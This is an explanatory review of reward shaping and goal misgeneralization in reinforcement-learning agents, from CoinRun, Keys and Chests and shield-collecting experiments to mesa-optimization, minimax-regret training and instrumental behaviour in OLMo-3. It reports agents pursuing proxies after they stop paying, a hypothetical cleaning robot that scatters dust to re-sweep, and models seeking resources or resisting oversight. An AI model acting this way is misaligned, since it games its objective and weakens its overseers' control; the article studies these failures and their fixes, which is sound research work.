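Another experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that a useful intermediate reward can be too strong. An agent had to learn to open boxes to get food, but the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of its 20,000-step life. The best of the 54,000 reward functions they tried made opening boxes slightly attractive in itself, so the agent practised opening them while they were empty and could eat as soon as food appeared. Some other reward functions made the agent keep both boxes open more often, but it ate less because it did not stop to eat after opening them.

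### Evolved evaluation functions

Animals face a similar problem, since reproductive success comes too late and too rarely to teach an individual what to do. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) argues that learning can improve an animal's chances only if the animal has an innate way to evaluate how its actions affect its fitness. Pain, for example, makes an animal avoid many things that would injure it.

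Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, tested whether such an evaluation could arise from natural selection alone. Each simulated organism inherited one network that scored its situation and another that chose its actions. The scoring network stayed fixed for life, while the action network learned from changes in the score. The organisms received no outside signal of which situations were good. Populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both evolution and learning than with either alone.

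In natural selection, the inherited score serves as an estimate of what leads to survival and offspring, but for the individual organism it is the reward, and nothing that happens during the organism's life can correct it. If the environment changes so that a higher score no longer helps the organism survive, it will still learn to raise the score.

Animal experiments suggest a way to tell a built-in reward from a learned estimate. Singh and colleagues describe evidence that a stimulus an animal has learned to associate with food behaves like a value estimate, losing its appeal unless food still follows it fairly often. The opportunity to explore keeps its appeal without any such pairing, and hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, so exploration behaves like something the animal wants for its own sake.

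The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels explain the difference by what the animal knows. In their argument, which Singh and colleagues quote, an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by simply trying to maximize its expected number of descendants, but an agent without that understanding can do better if it also values intermediate things such as eating. This agrees with the results for the foraging bird, which needed a different reward because its model of the world was wrong.

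### When an intermediate reward helps and when it harms

The foraging bird and the three-state environment give opposite results because the agents have different weaknesses. The bird's model gave it no reason to search, and the novelty reward provided one. The agent in the three-state environment could already find the best policy for the true reward, so changing the reward could only leave its behaviour the same or make it worse.

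A limited agent can still be harmed if it can collect the intermediate reward repeatedly without making progress. The bird's novelty reward partly prevents this, because an action repeated immediately earns no novelty reward. It also leads the bird to places where worms can be. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent apparently kept receiving the learned reward for the same position on the ladder. A designer who cannot rule out such loops can use a potential, but must then accept that it will not change the best policy.

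Singh and colleagues also chose the bird's reward by counting how many worms the bird ate under each candidate, which ruled out rewards that made it ignore food. That test applies only to environments like the ones they used. If each new worm appeared where the last one had been, a bird rewarded for eating could stay there and eat on every step. But the bird with the novelty reward would have good reason to leave, because eating again would earn it only 0.147, while an action it had not taken for ten steps would earn about 0.89.

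A reward that helps a weak agent can hold back a stronger one. The planner that tracks where the worm could be ate about 1,150 worms per 10,000 steps when its only reward was for eating. With the novelty reward, it would still have an incentive to wander after working out where to go. Designers who improve an agent's planning therefore need to check whether its intermediate rewards still help.

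## Agents that pursue an intermediate goal after it stops paying

The agent that stayed on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge had learned from a faulty reward, but other agents have kept pursuing an intermediate goal even though their reward was correct throughout training. Most of the evidence comes from small video games. Researchers trained an agent where an intermediate goal always led to reward, then tested it where that goal no longer did.

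### Two ways to fail in a new setting

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish *goal misgeneralization* from plain incompetence in an unfamiliar setting. Their definition has two conditions. The reward in the new setting must be low, and a goal must explain the agent's path better than a fixed habit does:

P(path | some goal) > P(path | some habit)

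The left side averages over many goals the agent might have, and the right side over many simple rules that turn an observation into a move.

Langosco and colleagues tried the test on scripted paths through a 20 × 20 grid. Some paths led straight to the square where the goal had been during training, although the goal had since moved. Such a path was about eight million times as likely under the goal hypothesis as under the habit hypothesis. Other paths mostly wandered at random, and the test gave only a 7% probability that these had a goal. The test therefore separates the two failures in a simple case. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments, and they did not do it for their video games.

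Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, by which they mean that a little extra training would be enough. Both definitions use "goal" to describe a pattern in the agent's behaviour, and neither requires the agent to represent a goal internally.

### Mesa-optimization

The earlier paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for ways to do so. If training produces a network that runs such a search, the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective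 may differ from the one used in training. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well until it can scatter the dust and sweep again.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest why training might favour a proxy. An agent that pursues intermediate goals directly, as animals evolved to pursue food, does not have to work out at every decision which of those goals lead to the final objective. It can use that computation for planning instead.

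Langosco and colleagues point out that their video-game experiments do not show mesa-optimization. Their agents are networks that turn the current image into a move, and nobody checked whether they search internally. A habit of heading for the nearest key could produce the same behaviour as a search for plans that yield many keys. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a broader term, "internally-represented goals", which also covers implicit representations that play a similar role in agents without explicit planning.

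AlphaZero's designers wrote its search themselves. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a built-in search might make it less useful for the network to learn its own. It could also let designers train the search's objective directly, as AlphaZero's training does by fitting the value head to game results. But they warned that training data would still not determine how a learned objective behaves in unfamiliar situations. KataGo's learned estimate fails in this way when it overrates rings of stones.

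### Keys without chests

In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze and receives a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key, and collecting a key gives no reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

Half the keys in the test mazes have no use, but the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them instead of opening the remaining chests.

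Training could produce this behaviour because treating every key as worth one chest is accurate in the training mazes. With K keys left, including those in hand, and C chests left, the agent can open at most min(K, C) chests. K is always smaller than C in training, so this maximum equals the number of keys. With ten keys and five chests, counting each key as one chest predicts ten openings when only five are possible, so the agent would value the last five keys even though it cannot use them.

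On this explanation, the agent's estimate of what keys are worth was correct in earlier mazes but is wrong in the new ones. The behaviour would then be an estimation error, although it looks like a desire for keys. The agent has no built-in search, so nobody can check whether it would change its move after finding that the extra keys are useless. It also has no memory of earlier images, so it cannot notice that the last few keys brought no reward.

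The detour also reduces the agent's reward less than it may appear to. If the agent still opens every chest before time runs out, it loses reward only through the discount for delay. It loses more in episodes where it never gets to the remaining chests.

### A critic and an actor that follow different proxies

In the game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps from left to right past enemies and obstacles. Touching a coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

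Two other teams reproduced the result. Shah and colleagues found that the agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it usually touched the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report in *CoinRun* that an agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels, while a crude rule that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. They think the small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. The coin may still have some influence, however, since Langosco and colleagues' agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

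The researchers also compared the value estimates of the CoinRun agent's critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been seeking the states the critic rated highest, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and fell while the actor kept going.

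| | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the reward | The coin, beside the end wall | The coin, wherever it is |
| What the critic rates highest | The end of the level | The place beside the wall, with or without a coin |
| What the actor does | Runs right and reaches the coin | Runs right, through the wall if it can |

The critic and the actor can disagree because they learn different things. The critic learns to predict reward, and in training the wall was a reliable sign that reward was near. The actor learns which moves turn out well, and moving right nearly always did. Every training level ended at the coin, so neither was trained on what lies beyond the wall.

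After training, the actor chooses every move without the critic. A designer who inspected only the critic would expect this agent to stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue a wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values. In AlphaZero, by contrast, an error in the value head can change the moves, because the search uses the value head's estimates.

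Moving right is a weaker example of an intermediate goal than collecting keys, because it could be a habit that requires no evaluation, combined with skill at jumping over obstacles. The experiment still shows that an agent's value estimates and its behaviour can depart from the objective in different ways.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which an agent earns +1 for each apple and −1 each time a monster catches it. Shields give no reward, but when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best plan is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

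One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples than it could have. Its behaviour fell between the best plan and a constant preference for shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

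This resembles a chess program that keeps taking material when doing so no longer helps. Shields were valuable during training, but only as protection. But the effect was partial, and longer episodes removed it without any change to the reward.

The shield collector has no obvious way to find out that shields have become useless, but Shah and colleagues also studied an agent whose observations included the reward it had just received. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, was penalised repeatedly and did far worse than random movement. Following the partner had always been right in training, so the agent had never needed to treat a penalty as a reason to stop.

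Continued training can correct such behaviour if the environment still lets the agent recover. In a third game, the agent earned reward by cutting down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. It first learned to cut as fast as it could, which stripped most of its environments of trees and kept its reward near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down all the trees, and they could not grow back whatever it learned afterwards.

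### Whether agents prefer simple or dense proxies

Langosco and colleagues predict that agents will tend to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the objective. A proxy may be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features, or because it is denser, meaning the agent encounters it more often.

The researchers suggest that the agent in Keys and Chests may have learned to collect keys partly because keys are denser than chest openings, meaning that they occur more often. This is true mainly at the start of training, when an agent may stumble on a key but fail to find a chest. An agent that completes a training maze opens one chest for every key it collects. In CoinRun, moving right gives a sign of progress at every step, but the critic's proxy, the end of the level, comes only once per level, just like the coin.

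Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training method evidently favours some features over others. But the researchers did not establish beforehand that colour was the simpler feature for this network, so the result does not test the prediction about simplicity.

None of these experiments varied the density or simplicity of a proxy while keeping everything else the same. Langosco and colleagues also cite Singh and colleagues, whose foraging bird did better with an added reward for novelty. The researchers chose that reward themselves, so it remains unclear whether an agent trained on the objective alone would acquire such a goal. The prediction is plausible, but the evidence so far is mostly explanations given after the result was known.

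### Whether the coin was ever the objective

One objection to the CoinRun example is that it seems unfair to say the agent departed from a specified objective, since nothing in the training favoured the coin over the end wall. Every training level had the coin beside that wall, so a reward for reaching the end would have come at practically the same moments as a reward for touching the coin. A learning algorithm that receives the same images and the same rewards will produce the same agent, so it made no difference that the designers had the coin in mind.

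Langosco and colleagues largely accept this. They write that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in their CoinRun and maze experiments if the learning algorithm favors a different goal from the one the designer intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says the goal was correctly specified, because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. That is true of the reward function, but the agent learns only from the rewards it gets in training.

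A better reply is that in the games with keys and shields, the training data did contain the missing information. The agent received a reward when a chest opened, never when it picked up a key. Hubinger and colleagues use an imaginary example to explain why this information may not help. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns on the lamp, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that pressing the button is not itself rewarded. But an agent that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp on will both press the button as often as they can. If training selects agents only by what they do, it would not favor either one.

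So the rewards can specify a single objective even when the agent's behaviour in training doesn't show which goal it has. This rebuts the claim that no single objective was specified, but a sceptic can still object that hoarding keys never reduced the agent's reward during training. To address this objection, an experiment needs some training levels where pursuing the proxy reduces reward.

### Adding levels that separate the goals

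When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with the coin at varying positions in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

Adding a few training levels that separate the proxy from the true goal does not always fix the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of these levels from 0.001% to 10% in three grid mazes. In the first two, a mouse looks for cheese, which is usually in the corner in the first maze and on a dish in the second. The third is a version of Keys and Chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the levels that separate the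 goals. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agent still pursued the proxy in the first and third mazes until about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the second, 1% was enough.

These agents sometimes lost reward in training by following the proxy, but they still learned to follow it because the average loss was small. Suppose the best possible return in every level is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible, it can end with this mouse. The mouse could then get no reward in a setting where the cheese is never in the corner.

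Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result and propose minimax regret as a different training objective. A policy's *regret* in a level is the best possible return there minus the policy's own return. Minimax regret training aims to make the policy's largest regret in any level as small as possible. An adversary chooses the levels, and for the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would keep choosing levels where the cheese is not in the corner and the regret can be as high as 1.

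The guarantee holds because, when the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret in every level. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so at most ε on average over any mixture of levels it may meet later.

Practical methods only approximate this. They keep a store of levels on which the agent seems to have high regret, and train it on those more often. ACCEL, the more flexible of the two methods the researchers tested, also edits stored levels to make new ones.

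| Maze | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed | Results of regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Worked at some lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL worked at all shares tested when given exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

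The failure in Keys and Chests comes from how the method estimates regret. It uses the highest return the agent has achieved in a level in place of the best possible return, which is unknown. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, although its real regret is two chests. The adversary then gains nothing by choosing that level. With exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze, ACCEL avoided the problem in all three games even when only 0.001% of levels separated the goals. For most real tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible return this way.

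The method also needs a source of levels that distinguish between the goals. When the training distribution contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The reward must also be correct in those rare levels, and a designer who has not foreseen them may not have provided one that is.

The thresholds are weak evidence about which proxies are hard to displace, because the mazes also differ in other ways. Agents kept pursuing a fixed location or a useful tool until it differed from the objective in about 10% of levels, but they stopped pursuing a visible object when it differed in 1%.

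Armstrong and colleagues tried another approach, for cases where the original training levels never separate the goals. Their method uses images from new levels, without any rewards, to generate different reward functions that fit the old data. In CoinRun, it produced one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. After a person chose one and the agent trained further on it, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. An agent that pursued the average of the two, without any human choice, got it in 65.4%. Armstrong works for a company, Aligned AI, and the method is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how general it is.

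### How low is a low reward

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the original definition requires low reward in the new setting but gives no threshold. An agent that gets 90% of the possible reward and one that destroys everything of value both fall short of the best policy, but the difference between them is what matters to anyone worried about harm.

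They propose two reference points. The *baseline value*, V₀, is the expected total reward if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the expected reward from a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. In the building game Minecraft, where a player may have spent years constructing a city, one such course of events would replace the city with random blocks. An agent's performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if:

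V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀

In one example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0. Performance is then catastrophic to degree 0.5 if it is 3.9 or lower, which means people get at most half the benefit they would have had without the agent.

By this standard, the best-known cases of goal misgeneralization are not harmful. Without an agent, nobody opens chests or collects coins, so the baseline is zero. The key collector still opens some chests and the CoinRun agent still gets many coins, so both do better than the baseline. The agent that followed a misleading partner was harmful, however, because its total reward was strongly negative and doing nothing would usually have earned about zero.

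The full definition cannot be used to measure that harm, because it applies only when the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value. When these games begin, people have not built up anything that an agent could destroy. The games show that an agent can competently pursue the wrong thing, but not how much damage this would do where there is more to lose.

### Language models

The nearest equivalent to surplus keys in a language model comes from an experiment without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a dialogue in which the computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown variables, so the computer had to ask the user for values before answering. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had none, it often asked a needless question,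 such as "What's 6?" before calculating 6 + 2. Since no reward was involved, the model may simply have been copying the form of the examples.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examines a related idea, *instrumental convergence*, in models trained by reinforcement learning. This is the idea that agents with many different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources or their own survival. The researchers tested OLMo-3, a language model, at several stages of its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from automatic checks of whether its own answers were correct.

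The rate of instrumental behaviour was 25.0% after the imitation stage. It rose to 46.1% around step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a version with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end of reinforcement learning.

In these runs, such behaviour increased sharply partway through training on correct answers, but the final models showed less of it than before reinforcement learning began. Comparing only the first and last versions would have missed the temporary increase. The results cover one family of models.

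Passing the checks on OLMo-3's answers is not known to have required seeking resources or resisting oversight, so the study also does not show whether a model would, like the key collector, keep taking a step after it stops helping it earn reward. A closer test would train a model by reinforcement learning on questions that always require looking something up, then count how often it still looks things up when the question already contains the answer.
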